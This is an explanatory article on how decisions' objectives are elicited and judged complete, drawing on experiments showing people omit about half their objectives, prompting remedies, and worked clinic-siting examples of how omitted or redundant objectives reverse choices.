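# Can AI agents reliably generate the full set of objectives a decision should serve?

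## What a set of objectives is and when it is complete

Decision analysis is the study of how people should choose between options when they want several things at once. An analyst usually starts by listing those things, called objectives, then scores each option against every objective, weights the scores and adds them up. Researchers have worked out the scoring and weighting in great detail but have paid much less attention to how to make the list. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney once described building it as "much more art than science", and some thirty years later Marttunen, Haag and colleagues still found that apt in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*. AI language models can write such a list in seconds, but whether anyone should rely on it depends on what makes a list good.

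A decision is a choice among options, which are the courses of action open to whoever decides. An objective is something a person wants the decision to achieve, and analysts write it with a verb, an object and a direction, as in "minimise patients' travel time". If this were instead a target, such as "get travel time under 25 minutes", 26 minutes would be a failure and 15 would be no better than 24. With objectives, a good result on one can make up for a poor result on another. A stakeholder is a person or group whom the decision affects or who has a right to a say in it. The UK Government Analysis Function, in *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), distinguishes "decision stakeholders", whose preferences formally enter the analysis, from other stakeholders, who advise and help everybody understand the problem. An AI agent is a language model that also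 takes actions, such as interviewing people or searching records.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a city must choose between two sites for a new clinic. One is beside the railway station and the other is out on the ring road. The planners have four objectives and these invented forecasts:

| Objective | Station site | Ring-road site |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise patients' travel time | 20 minutes on average | 30 minutes on average |
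| Minimise cost | £9 million | £7 million |
| Maximise staff retention | 90% stay each year | 80% stay each year |
| Minimise noise for neighbours | 60 homes within earshot | 5 homes within earshot |

### Ends and means

A fundamental objective matters for its own sake in the decision at hand, while a means objective matters only because it helps to achieve another one. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) illustrates the difference with "increase my knowledge". This is a means objective for people who want to learn only because it may bring a pay rise, and a fundamental objective for people who enjoy knowing things. One group in the study was business students choosing a summer internship. The list of possible objectives they were shown included both more knowledge of an industry and good pay, but the researchers could not tell from a tick beside the first whether a student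 valued knowledge for its own sake. They therefore did not try to separate the two types, and their counts of forgotten objectives include both.

Asking why an objective matters helps distinguish means from ends. In the clinic illustration, a manager who wants to keep staff might answer that patients do better with a nurse who knows them, and that recruitment is expensive. Both answers make retention a means, and the second is already covered by the cost objective. A union representative might answer that a workplace people want to stay in is worth having in itself. Retention stays on the list provisionally, because it is unclear whether it is a means or an end.

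Whether an objective is fundamental always depends on the decision, because asking why it matters has no natural stopping point. Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking* gives the example of a regulator dealing with carbon monoxide, which could aim to minimise emissions, concentrations in the air, people's exposure or damage to health. Each is a means to the next, and each step up brings in more things the regulator could do. Similarly, the city presumably cares about patients' travel time because people skip appointments that are hard to reach, and their health suffers. But if the objective becomes "improve patients' health", home visits and new bus routes become options too, and the city is no longer just choosing between two sites.

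Means objectives are still useful because they suggest options. For example, concern about retention might prompt someone to propose a crèche. But means objectives cause trouble when people use them alongside fundamental objectives to compare options.

### Nine properties of a good set

Keeney proposed nine properties that a set of fundamental objectives should have. Simon and Siebert's *ChatGPT vs. Experts* used these properties to grade lists written by AI, and the wording below follows that paper. The clinic examples are illustrations.

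| Property | Requirement | Clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | The objective must matter in finding the best option | Nobody would pick a site for the view from its waiting room |
| Controllable | The choice must affect how well the objective is met | Neither site changes how bad the flu season is |
| Measurable | A clear measure must capture it | Noise becomes the number of homes within earshot |
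| Operational | Someone must be able to get the information | The city can survey staff about each site, but not staff it will hire in 2045 |
| Understandable | Every stakeholder must grasp it | "Travel time" passes and "isochrone coverage" fails |
| Complete | The set must cover everything that might reasonably affect the choice | Without noise, the set ignores 60 households |
| Nonredundant | The set must count nothing twice | "Minimise distance to a bus stop" counts travel time again |
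| Concise | The set must group very similar objectives | Ambulance noise and delivery noise become one objective |
| Decomposable | People must be able to judge each objective separately and then combine the results | The worth of ten minutes' travel must not hinge on staff turnover |

The first five tests apply to each objective on its own, and the last four apply to the whole set. A reader can check whether "minimise patients' travel time" is understandable by reading it alone, but can spot redundancy only by comparing it with the other objectives. So twenty excellent objectives can still make a bad set. At the clinic, minutes of travel, kilometres of travel, changes of bus and ease of parking would each pass the first five tests, but together they would count the journey four times.

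Some of the properties also conflict with each other. Keeney's definition of "controllable" is stricter than the one in the table. It requires the options under consideration to include every way the decision maker can influence the objective. A forum summary of *Value-Focused Thinking* illustrates the conflict with the choice of what to eat for dinner. Quality of life is essential to that choice but hardly controllable, because most of what a person can do about it has nothing to do with dinner. Narrowing the objective enough to make it controllable may leave one that nobody cares about.

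Completeness and conciseness conflict more obviously. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, mention a US Air Force study that compared 43 system concepts on 134 measures. According to Marttunen and colleagues, public decisions tend to accumulate too many objectives, partly because specialists describe their own field in detail and partly because stakeholders add objectives that favour the option they already prefer. Bond and colleagues, by contrast, found that people asked for their objectives leave out about half of them. But those people were working alone on personal decisions, while a public process has a facilitator trying to include everyone. An AI could plausibly list too many objectives or too few.

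### The value function and why it needs separable objectives

The standard way to turn an objective set into a ranking is the additive value function:

$$V(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, v_i(x_i)$$

Here $x$ is an option, $n$ is the number of objectives, and $x_i$ is how the option performs on objective $i$, in any suitable units. The function $v_i$ converts that performance to a common scale, with 0 for the worst level under consideration and 1 for the best. The weights $w_i$ are between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The option's overall value, $V(x)$, therefore also lies between 0 and 1.

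With only two sites, $v_i$ is 1 for the better site on each objective and 0 for the other. (A third site 25 minutes away would score between 0 and 1 on travel time.) Suppose the city weights travel time at 0.40, cost at 0.30, retention at 0.15 and noise at 0.15. The station site is better on travel time and retention, so its value is 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55. The ring-road site gets 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45.

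The weights measure how much the gap between worst and best matters, not how important travel or money is in general. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety is a high priority for the family, but if every car on the shortlist is about equally safe, safety should get very little weight.

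Adding things up like this requires an additive value function. Smith and Dyer explain that, with three or more objectives, one exists if and only if the measures are mutually preferentially independent. This means that a person's preferences within any group of objectives don't depend on the levels at which the rest are fixed. Preferences about the clinic can break this rule. The city might be willing to pay £2 million to save patients ten minutes if most staff stay, but would rather keep the money if half the staff left every year and the clinic kept cancelling appointments. No fixed weights can reproduce both choices, because the formula gives ten minutes the same value whatever happens to retention.

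The problem arises because retention is a means objective. It matters here because it keeps appointments running, and a quick journey is worth little if there is no appointment at the end. One fix is to merge the objectives that interact. Another is to replace retention with what it serves, such as the number of appointments the clinic honours.

The spending supplement points out a useful warning sign, which is when a stakeholder answers a scoring question with "it depends on" some other criterion. Correlated scores alone are a weaker sign. Cheap land tends to be far out, so a lower cost often goes with a longer journey, yet people may have stable views about how to trade one against the other.

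Smith and Dyer warn that a person or AI collecting these judgements can be misled by asking which level of a measure is halfway between two others. Suppose someone values a life as its quality, multiplied by the square root of its length and by some function of yearly consumption. Her preferences pass the independence test, since taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Asked which quality is halfway between 0.2 and 1, she will naturally say 0.6. The correct additive function needs 0.447, because quality grows by the same factor from 0.2 to 0.447 as from 0.447 to 1. If the analyst accepts 0.6 and treats the other measures in the same way, the resulting sum can rank options wrongly. The analyst should instead ask how much of something else she would give up for each half of the improvement, which is much harder to answer. The simpler question relies on people being able to compare the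 sizes of improvements and on those comparisons also being independent across measures, which even a faultless set of objectives does not guarantee.

### Three senses of "complete"

Completeness is the hardest of the nine properties to define, though it looks like the simplest. Keeney warns in *Developing Objectives and Attributes* (2007) that listing a complete set of fundamental objectives is not simple. It is difficult partly because "complete" has at least three meanings.

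The least demanding standard of completeness is that the set contains everything the person can list. Researchers can test this directly by asking her for her objectives, giving her time to answer, and comparing her list with the set. But this test measures what comes to mind, which is a poor guide to what she wants.

A complete set could instead contain every objective she would endorse on reflection, which is closer to what people usually mean. Earlier researchers quoted by Bond and colleagues implied this standard when they remarked that people often choose using objectives that would not be "most critical to them upon reflection". The procedure Bond and colleagues used partly applies it. Participants first listed their objectives unaided. They then ticked the ones that applied to them on a long master list prepared in advance, and matched their own items to those they had ticked. Anything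 they ticked but had not listed counted as an omission. However, ticking an item takes rather little reflection, and a master list can remind people only of objectives its compilers thought of. Evidence can therefore test this sense of "complete" only approximately.

In the most demanding sense, a set of objectives is complete when it contains everything a good decision ought to serve. Public bodies often use a similar standard. UK rules require decisions on public investment to seek to maximise social welfare, and the Government Analysis Function tells facilitators to challenge views that come from personal aspirations instead of the organisation's aims. In the clinic illustration, every resident consulted might be able-bodied and indifferent to step-free access, even after long thought, but the city should still include it as an objective. A survey could not refute this, because it is a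 claim about ethics and law. Evidence can show whether a list covers the duties in a statute or matches a set that experts have published. These narrower checks are useful, but they measure agreement with a standard that somebody has already chosen.

### What an AI would have to do

An AI can help list objectives in three ways. It can prompt the person with questions and let them supply the objectives, draft a list from a description of the decision, or infer objectives from what people have said and done. An AI that drafts the list may know a lot about clinics but nothing about these residents. An AI that infers objectives may know that a man has always used the nearest clinic, but not whether he values his time or has no car.

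An AI agent needs both high recall and high precision to do any of these reliably. Recall is the share of people's objectives that its list includes, and precision is the share of the objectives on its list that people hold. If the people affected by the clinic hold ten objectives and the AI lists eight, six of which are among the ten, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. The two figures need to be considered together, since an AI that listed fifty objectives, including all ten, would have full recall but only 20% precision.

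It also needs the people concerned to endorse the result. A set of objectives can be precise without being endorsed. An AI might correctly detect that a councillor wants the site that pleases a donor, but he would disown that objective if he saw it written down. Endorsement also has to come before the scoring, and the spending supplement treats it as essential to check the criteria with stakeholders at that stage.

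Finally, a high average recall can hide a complete failure. If an AI produces nine perfect lists and one that contains none of the right objectives, its average recall is 90%, but the city that got the last list can't use it.

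## How many of their own objectives people leave out, and which prompts recover them

Bond and colleagues found in three experiments with business students that people leave out about half of their objectives. They published the experiments in 2008 alongside a case from a software company. Until then, most researchers had assumed that anyone who knew enough about a decision could list what they wanted from it. In 2010, the same three researchers tested prompts that might recover the missing objectives. Several are only a sentence or two long, so an AI agent could easily use them. But they are worth using only if the gap is real, and part of it may come from how the researchers counted.

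### List, tick, match, rate

Participants in the 2008 experiments listed their objectives, ticked items on a master list of about thirty, and matched the ticked items to their own. They then ranked or rated the ticked objectives by importance. A ticked objective counts as self-generated if it matched one of the participant's own items, and as recognised if it matched none.

Suppose the city asks a resident what she wants from the new clinic's location. She writes "quick to get to", "easy parking" and "no rise in council tax". She then ticks seven objectives on the city's master list. Three match the items she wrote, so they count as self-generated. The other four, including step-free access and a safe walk after dark, count as recognised. The recall of her own list is therefore three out of seven, or 43%.

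A broad item such as "good for my career" could match several ticked objectives and count toward all of them. An item that matched nothing on the master list was not counted.

Two of the experiments concerned the participants' past choice of where to study for a business degree. The third involved first-year students who were still choosing a summer internship. These students had a week to think, received a reminder partway through, and were encouraged to consult other people.

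| | Business school (full-time students) | Business school (executive students) | Summer internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Items on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Objectives ticked, on average | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Self-generated | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Missed at least one of their top five | 71% | 79% | Rated, not ranked |

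In each experiment, the students had come up with 44% to 46% of the objectives they ticked on the master list. The objectives they only recognised from the list outnumbered the ones they generated themselves all three times, but the difference was statistically reliable only among the full-time students, so it is safer to say that students left out about half of their objectives than more than half. The internship students had a week to think and did no better, but this comparison is loose because their decision and master list were different.

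Some of the missing objectives were important. 10% of the full-time students and 35% of the executive students had not written down the objective they later ranked first. The internship students rated every objective they had ticked, using a scale from 1 to 9. The objectives they had generated themselves averaged 7.4, and those they had only recognised averaged 6.8. People do seem to think of the more important objectives first, but the difference in importance is small.

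### What a tick is worth

Participants might have ticked extra items to look thorough. Bond and colleagues reply that the participants were anonymous and so had nobody to impress, but this is not entirely convincing, because the researchers e-mailed the executive and internship students personal lists based on their earlier answers. A better reply is that people who ticked items for show would be unlikely to rate them as important. The executive students ranked their top ten objectives about a week after ticking them, when they would have had trouble remembering which ones they had thought of themselves. The objectives they had only recognised still came close behind, with an average rank of 5.8, against 5.1 for their own.

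The researchers also added two items to the internship students' rating sheet. One, "allows me to mentor other employees", was not on the master list or any student's own list, and it averaged 2.9 out of 9. The other, about improving communication skills, was on the master list, but only five students had ticked it, and it averaged 4.7. The students therefore didn't rate everything highly, which suggests that the 6.8 for recognised objectives reflects how much those objectives mattered to them.

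However, the mentoring item appeared only at the rating stage, so nobody could tick it. The experiment therefore did not measure how often people tick objectives they do not hold. Putting a few such items on the master list and counting the ticks would have measured this, but it would not have shown whether someone already held an objective or formed the preference on reading it.

High ratings are also weaker evidence of what matters most than they look. In *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, about 800 patients of family doctors rated statements about what would matter to them in serious illness. Living as long as possible had a median rating of 10 out of 10, and so did being comfortable and suffering as little as possible. Some ratings had very little connection with the treatment the patients said they would prefer. Someone can sincerely want both a long life and a comfortable one, but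 if she gives both full marks, her ratings don't show which she would give up. Similarly, a student who gives "allows me to meet interesting people" a 7 might not accept any less pay for it.

The matching also introduced errors in both directions. Students matched their objectives to the master list generously, which made their lists look more complete. One matched "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" to an item about contact with senior managers, and another matched an enjoyable environment to networking. But the full-time students each wrote an average of 1.8 objectives that matched nothing on the master list. If these count as objectives they held and remembered, the share of their objectives they came up with rises from 44% to about 51%.

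The size of the gap also depends on how finely the master list divides objectives. The internship list had separate entries for a better résumé, better prospects of a full-time job, a possible offer from the same firm, and a well-respected company. A student who wrote "help me get a good job" and matched it to only one of these would appear to have forgotten the other three. A coarser list would have shown a smaller gap. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because people sometimes forgot even the objective they ranked first. But the figure of one half is specific to these lists, so the designer of an AI agent shouldn't treat it as a constant of human memory.

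### Twelve executives and 39 objectives

Students filling in a questionnaire have little reason to list every objective, but the executives of Seagate Software had more. The disc-drive maker Seagate had bought about a dozen software firms and needed to turn them into one company with a common purpose. In 1995 Keeney began working with the head of Seagate Software to set out what the company wanted to achieve.

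Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each. He started by asking about their objectives, hopes and plans for the new organisation and noted every statement that implied an objective. Then he steered them towards areas they had barely mentioned, such as customers, shareholders, society and their own careers. Afterwards he sent each executive a written list of the objectives they had expressed, with a diagram of how these led to one another, and invited changes. He merged the results into 39 specific objectives in eight categories.

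On average, an executive named 14 of the 39 objectives, or 36%. The longest individual list had 23 and the shortest had 8. The most common objectives, building integrated software and sustaining growth, were each named by nine of the 12 executives. Only one executive named any objective for society, although Keeney's questions covered society.

The 36% is not directly comparable with the students' 45% or so. The executives agreed as a group that the merged list of 39 objectives represented what the company wanted. They didn't each tick the objectives they held, which would have been a much stricter test. The figure also depends on the number of interviews, because each extra person can lengthen the merged list and so lower everyone else's share, even though nobody has forgotten anything more. An executive may also reasonably leave out objectives that a colleague handles, as a sales director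 might with staff benefits.

Still, even Keeney's interviews left every executive well short of the merged list. He was as experienced at this as anyone, and he asked about neglected areas and gave people time to correct the record, roughly as a designer would want an AI interviewer to do. The shortfall is one argument for pooling several people's answers.

### Narrow thinking or shallow thinking

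Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, first looked for the cause by asking people. They had 94 students list their objectives for buying a poster, tick the ones that applied on a list of 36, and explain why they had missed so many. Of the 78 usable answers, 49% described thinking too narrowly, by fixing on a few aspects of the choice, and 36% described thinking too shallowly, with answers such as "lack of thought". The students were told in the question that people are often surprised by how many objectives they miss, which probably encouraged even satisfied students to find fault with their lists.

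The researchers then looked for narrow thinking in the data from 2008. They sorted each master list into four categories and ranked the categories for each student by how many of the objectives in each she had come up with on her own. In one of the experiments, students had come up with an average of 2.60 objectives in their best category and 0.58 in their worst. The researchers calculated that these averages would have been 1.84 and 1.36 if students had come up with the same proportion of the objectives in every category. They concluded that people dwell on some categories and neglect others.

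That conclusion is shaky, because ranking each student's categories by how many objectives she remembered from them produces a gap between best and worst even when recall is random. If someone holds 14 objectives in categories of four, four, three and three, and remembers six at random, her best category will contain about 2.5 of the six on average and her worst about 0.6. This is a rough check, since students varied in how many objectives they ticked and remembered. But these averages are so close to the real ones that the analysis gives little reason to believe the students thought narrowly.

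Shallow thinking has better support as an explanation, although Bond and colleagues argued in 2008 that lack of effort was not the cause. They reasoned that if it were, the students who wrote the fewest objectives should have recognised the most, and they found no such pattern. But some people may write more and tick more than others, which would hide the effect of effort. One of their 2010 experiments tested effort more directly by giving only some students a reason to try harder.

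### Headings and second attempts

Headings may help people think more broadly about their objectives. Bond and colleagues tried them with 20 doctoral students who were choosing a dissertation topic or had recently begun to settle on one. The students listed an average of 7.25 objectives unaided. They then turned to a page with five headings, such as "personal objectives after graduating", and added an average of 4.5 more.

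The gain was smaller when the students matched their additions to a master list. Of the 21.9 objectives they ticked on it on average, their unaided lists had included 9.6 and the additions covered another 2.9, which raised recall from 44% to 57%. Evidently some of the 4.5 new items reworded earlier ones or matched nothing on the master list. The students still rated the added objectives nearly as important as the original ones, at an average of 7.3 against 7.7.

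Because the students got the headings and a second attempt together, the researchers could not tell which had helped. They therefore tested different students, giving some of them headings from the start and no second attempt. The 158 who completed the task were business students recalling their choice of school. Those with headings such as "professional costs" and "personal benefits" listed 12.7 objectives on average, while those with a blank page listed 9.2. Yet both groups then recognised another 7.9 on the master list, perhaps because the headings led people to split the same concerns into more items.

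A third group of students in that experiment saw examples on the first four lines: school reputation, core marketing quality, school ranking and faculty reputation. Afterwards they recognised 10.8 objectives that they had not listed, against 7.9 for the students who started with a blank page. The examples apparently made their lists less complete, perhaps partly because three of the four were about reputation or rank. The result still raises a serious concern about AI agents that open with suggestions.

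### A warning works better than an invitation

The largest of the 2010 experiments tested the effect of effort on 295 business students. About half were still choosing an internship, and the rest had already chosen one. The two groups did equally well. Each student first listed their objectives, 6.4 on average, and then received one of six prompts at random.

One prompt was just a request for the students to review their list and add anything they had missed. The other five opened with a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives at the first attempt, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more with little extra effort.

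| Prompt | Objectives added, on average | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list, with no warning | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Inviting students to review their lists had almost no effect. Four out of five decided their list was fine and moved on. An AI agent that ends an interview by asking "Is there anything else?" is using much the same prompt, so it should not take "no" as a sign that the list is complete.

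People added five times as many objectives when told that their list was probably missing half of them. Specific targets raised the number further. Students asked for three more added about three, and those asked for nine added about five, so the higher target helped even though most people presumably missed it. People added 3.56 objectives with the headings and 2.77 with the warning alone, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the suspicion that people omit objectives more because they think too shallowly than because they think too narrowly.

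These counts are of items written down, so they probably overstate the gain in recall. Among the doctoral students, the number of new objectives on the master list was only about two thirds of the number of items they added. If the same ratio held here, a target of nine would recover about three objectives instead of five, which would still be a large gain from one extra sentence in the prompt.

A target of nine more objectives could also lead people to list some they don't care about. The ratings suggest that this didn't happen much, since added objectives averaged 7.23 out of 9 and original ones 7.28. But the warning had just told the students that overlooked objectives are as important as the rest, which may have raised their ratings. The doctoral students are a cleaner comparison because they had no such message, and they rated their added objectives only slightly lower than their original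 ones.

### Why early examples hinder recall

The harm done by examples closely resembles an effect known in memory research as part-list cueing. When people try to recall a list of words they studied earlier, those who are shown some of the words as a reminder often recall fewer of the others than people who get no reminder.

*The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* (Lehmer and Bäuml, 2018) reviews three explanations for why examples can make other items harder to recall. The examples may keep coming to mind and block other items. Recalling the examples may suppress the memory of other items. Or the examples may disrupt the order in which someone was going to search her memory. The review reports evidence for each explanation under different conditions. Researchers have also seen the effect when people draw on general knowledge instead of a list they have just studied, which is closer to trying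 to think of one's objectives.

The timing of reminders makes a large difference to how much people recall. In *Self-paced part-list cuing*, Wallner and Bäuml (2021) had students study 24 nouns and then gave them two minutes to recall 12 of them. Students recalled 49% with no reminder, but only 37% when they saw the other 12 nouns at the start. A third group could call up those other nouns whenever they liked. They waited an average of 50 seconds and recalled 47%, which was not significantly different from the group with no reminder. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the reminders split into three batches, early reminders again reduced recall and self-timed ones did not.

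The likely reason is that students had already written down most of what they would remember by the time they asked for the reminder. In a follow-up group without reminders, recall reached 43% after one minute and 49% after two. A late reminder could therefore do little harm, but it also didn't help students recall the remaining words. This evidence alone gives an AI agent no reason to offer examples, but a suggested objective, unlike a reminder in a memory experiment, may itself be something the person wants. For example, the resident in the clinic illustration who sees "step-free access" can add it to her list.

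The rule about early examples has an exception. Lehmer and Bäuml describe experiments in which people had lost touch with the setting where they learned the words, for instance because 48 hours had passed. In some of these experiments, reminders improved recall, apparently by bringing that setting back to mind. A reminder at the start might similarly help a patient thinking back to a clinic she last visited years ago, but this is speculation because the experiments used word lists, not objectives.

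### Listing first, suggestions last

Based on their experiments, Bond and colleagues recommend that a person first list her objectives alone. Someone should then tell her that many are probably missing and challenge her to add a specific number. They suggest aiming to double the original list, since participants usually listed 30% to 50% of their objectives at the first attempt. Headings may help at this point and are unlikely to do harm. If a master list exists, she should look at it only at the end.

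In the clinic illustration, an AI agent following this order would start by asking the resident an open question, without giving examples. If she named three objectives, the agent would explain that most people miss about half and ask for three more. It might then mention broad areas such as getting to the clinic, the building and the effect on neighbours. Finally, it would show her a prepared list of objectives for siting a clinic and ask her to reject items as readily as she accepted them.

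None of these experiments compared the whole sequence with its reverse. The case for it combines separate findings, including the harm done by early examples and the success of second attempts. Starting with the unaided list also has a practical advantage, because it leaves a record of what the person thought of before anyone influenced her, whereas an agent that opens with suggestions can't find out whether she would have mentioned them herself.

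The final step, checking a master list, still matters when the earlier ones have gone well. After their second attempt, the doctoral students had still missed about 43% of the objectives they later ticked. That makes the master list the most productive prompt in these experiments, but also the most vulnerable to careless ticking. Bond and colleagues note that most personal decisions have no master list, and suggest substitutes such as consumer guides and conversations with people facing the same choice. A language model could draft a list for almost any decision, but the experiments did not test how good such a list would be.

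In groups, each member should finish her own list before discussion begins. According to Lehmer and Bäuml, people who recall something together produce less than the same number of people who work separately and then combine their answers. The effect resembles part-list cueing, with other people's contributions serving as the unhelpful examples. An AI agent consulting residents about the clinic should therefore not show one resident another's answers until both have answered.

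### Evidence from outside the business school

Business students choosing schools and internships are an unusual group making unusually personal decisions. The most relevant check is *Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning* (Haag, Zürcher and Lienert, 2019), which reports an online survey of 71 stakeholders in five real wastewater decisions in Switzerland. When they brainstormed without help, they named an average of 3.3 objectives, about half as many as the students usually named. They also overlooked objectives that they later considered important.

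Haag and colleagues tried three remedies. Category headings again did not help substantially, nor did asking people to take someone else's perspective. A master list did help, raising the average to 12 objectives and spreading them over 5.3 categories instead of 2.9. The results confirm that students are not the only people who leave objectives out. But ticking a box takes much less effort than writing a sentence, so a master list will always do best when remedies are judged by the number of objectives. None of the three remedies included a target or a warning that the list was missing half its objectives, so the prompt that took the least effort in the 2010 experiments remains untested on public decisions like these.

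Newer methods have even less evidence behind them. In *Gamifying and evaluating problem structuring*, Aubert, McConville and colleagues (2022) designed a card game to get stakeholders talking about their objectives for wastewater, reasoning that people who enjoy the task will think harder. They tested it on ten students, and acknowledge that few studies evaluate such games rigorously and that some lack a control group.

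Some evidence suggests that questions from an AI can have a similar effect to the prompts above. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), programmers worked with an assistant that asked them about design decisions in their software. They most often credited its questions with making them realise that there was a decision to make. One programmer thought he or she would have missed at least five decisions without them. With Claude Code, a coding agent that did not question them in this way, the programmers relied mainly on their own knowledge and experience. The benefit depended on how good the questions were, and the programmers judged their own omissions without a master list to check against. The study also concerned design decisions rather than objectives, though people often overlook both until someone asks.

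Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that forgetting objectives leads to worse decisions. They propose an experiment to test whether people make fewer errors in a hypothetical choice if they first get help with their objectives. The nearest evidence here is from *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?*, where participants came up with better options when they had their objectives in front of them, whether or not they had experience of the decision. A forgotten objective can therefore do harm before anyone scores the options, because nobody looks for an option that would satisfy it.

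## How a missing or superfluous objective changes the choice

Forgetting an objective can lead people to choose the wrong option even when they are considering all of them. Often the omission doesn't change the choice, and the additive value function can be used to work out when it does.

Suppose the city has surveyed a dozen new sites for its clinic and narrowed them to two, A and B. Scores run from 0 for the worst of the dozen to 1 for the best. Staff retention counts here as an end in itself, as the union representative wanted.

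| Objective | Weight | Site A | Site B | Weight × B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise patients' travel time | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.105 |
| Minimise cost | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Maximise staff retention | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.125 |
| Minimise noise for neighbours | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.045 |
| Overall value | 1 | 0.600 | 0.665 | +0.065 |

Site B wins by 0.665 to 0.600. If nobody mentions staff retention, the other weights add up to 0.75, so the planners divide each by 0.75 to make them sum to 1. Site A then wins by 0.70 to 0.62, and the city builds in the wrong place. The planners' scores and arithmetic are correct, so checking them would not reveal the problem.

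### The reversal rule

The last column of the table explains the result. Write $d_i$ for B's score minus A's on objective $i$, and $M$ for B's overall margin, which is the sum of all the $w_i d_i$. If the planners leave out objective $k$ and rescale the other weights, the margin becomes

$$M' = \frac{M - w_k d_k}{1 - w_k}$$

The denominator is positive, so rescaling changes the size of the margin but not its sign. The choice therefore reverses when $w_k d_k$ is greater than $M$, meaning that the omitted objective's weight multiplied by the winner's lead on it exceeds the winner's overall margin. For staff retention, the product is 0.125 and the margin is 0.065, so omitting it reverses the choice. Noise contributes only 0.045, so B would still win without it. Cost has the same weight as retention, but omitting it would not change the choice because the sites tie on it.

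When several objectives are missing, their contributions add up, so restoring only some of them can make the choice worse. A list containing only cost and noise favours B. Adding travel time makes it favour A, and adding retention, the fourth and last objective, makes it favour B again. An AI agent that recovers some of the missing objectives therefore can't assume it has improved the decision.

The city loses 0.065 of value by building on site A. By the same algebra, leaving out one objective can never lose more value than that objective's weight, however many options there are, because no two scores differ by more than 1. When two options are close in value, an omission can easily reverse their ranking, but choosing the wrong one loses little.

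All this assumes that the remaining weights keep their proportions. Whether they do depends on where the weights come from. Suppose an analyst estimates them from the city's past choices, and the city has often picked central sites partly because staff liked them. If the model omits retention, the estimated weight on travel time will include some of that preference. Bond and colleagues warn that choice models will often suffer from this "omitted variable bias", because people forget to report objectives that affect their choices. Fry, Rinks and Ringuest (1996), in *Comparing the predictive validity of alternatively assessed multi-attribute preference models*, simulated decisions with missing attributes and imperfect answers, and found that the quality of the predictions depended on the procedure for eliciting preferences.

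### Objectives that move together

An omission does little harm when the missing objective favours the same option as the rest of the list. If sites that do well on one objective usually do well on the others, the site that leads on a partial list will probably lead on the full one. The omission mattered at the clinic because the site with the shortest journeys was also the one that staff were most likely to leave.

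Leaving out an objective can change the choice even when that objective closely tracks one of the others. Visitors' travel time, for instance, would closely track patients' travel time, but leaving it out would give short journeys too little weight, and a site that should win because of them might lose. The planners could fix this by giving patients' travel time the combined weight of both objectives.

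Simulations show that the loss from leaving out objectives depends on how much the objectives agree. *Escaping the Tyranny of Choice* (Fasolo, McClelland and Todd, 2005) describes a 1987 study in which F. H. Barron ranked 15 American cities as places to live, using nine equally weighted attributes such as climate, housing and crime. The attributes mostly conflicted, and nearly every city was better than each of the others in some respect. Choosing on fewer than nine attributes could lose a substantial proportion of the value at stake. Barron scored this loss from 0, when the partial list led to the best city, to 1, when it led to the worst.

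Fasolo and colleagues then ran their own simulations, with 21 options and six attributes. They chose an option using one to five of the attributes, checked its value on all six, and repeated this 1,000 times for each condition. When the attributes agreed, one or two were enough to keep the loss within 10%. When they conflicted and had equal weights, five were needed. The same was true of a set of real digital cameras. But when the weights were unequal, the most important attribute alone was enough, even if the attributes conflicted.

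That last result is less reassuring than it sounds because the weighting formula gave the top attribute about 41% of the total weight and the bottom one less than 3%, so ignoring the bottom few lost little. People also have to remember their most important objective, which the business students did not always do. And because the objectives they forgot mattered to them almost as much as the rest, their decisions look more like the equal-weights case. An earlier study by Barron and Barrett, which Fasolo and colleagues cite, also used unequal weights and found that the loss became negligible only when almost all the attributes were included.

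Shortlisting makes conflict between objectives more likely. Planners usually begin by discarding any site that is worse than some rival in at least one respect and better in none. Fasolo and colleagues point out that the remaining options have negatively correlated attributes. Choosing from a careful shortlist is therefore the kind of decision in which a missing objective does the most harm. With only two options left, there is also no near-best option to fall back on.

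### Counting the journey twice

Adding an objective can also reverse the choice. Suppose the planners have all four objectives and someone proposes a fifth, "maximise bus lines nearby". Site A scores 0.9 on it and site B scores 0.5. Everyone agrees that good bus services matter as much as short journeys, so the new objective gets the same weight, 0.35. The weights now sum to 1.35, and after they are rescaled to sum to 1, A wins by 0.678 to 0.622.

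The city wants bus lines only because they shorten journeys, so bus lines are a means objective. Adding them as an objective raises travel's share of the total weight from 35% to 52%, although nobody cares more about travel than before. The new objective gives A an extra 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14 before rescaling, which is more than B's lead of 0.065. Any weight above about 0.16 would have reversed the choice.

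A longer list of objectives can be worse than a shorter one, even if every item sounds sensible. Language models tend to list means objectives alongside the ends they serve, so they are prone to counting the same benefit twice. An objective that nobody holds also distorts the options' total scores, unless the options tie on it.

The harm comes from the extra weight. If the planners had split the original 0.35 equally between travel time and bus lines, B would still have won, by about 0.648 to 0.600. A cleaner solution is to use the number of bus lines only to forecast travel time, without giving it a weight of its own. *Using attributes to predict objectives in preference models* examines this approach for people who receive a ready-made list of attributes. They first identify their objectives, then estimate how the attributes affect each one. In the paper's simulations, this worked better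 than weighting the attributes directly.

### Tests on real decisions

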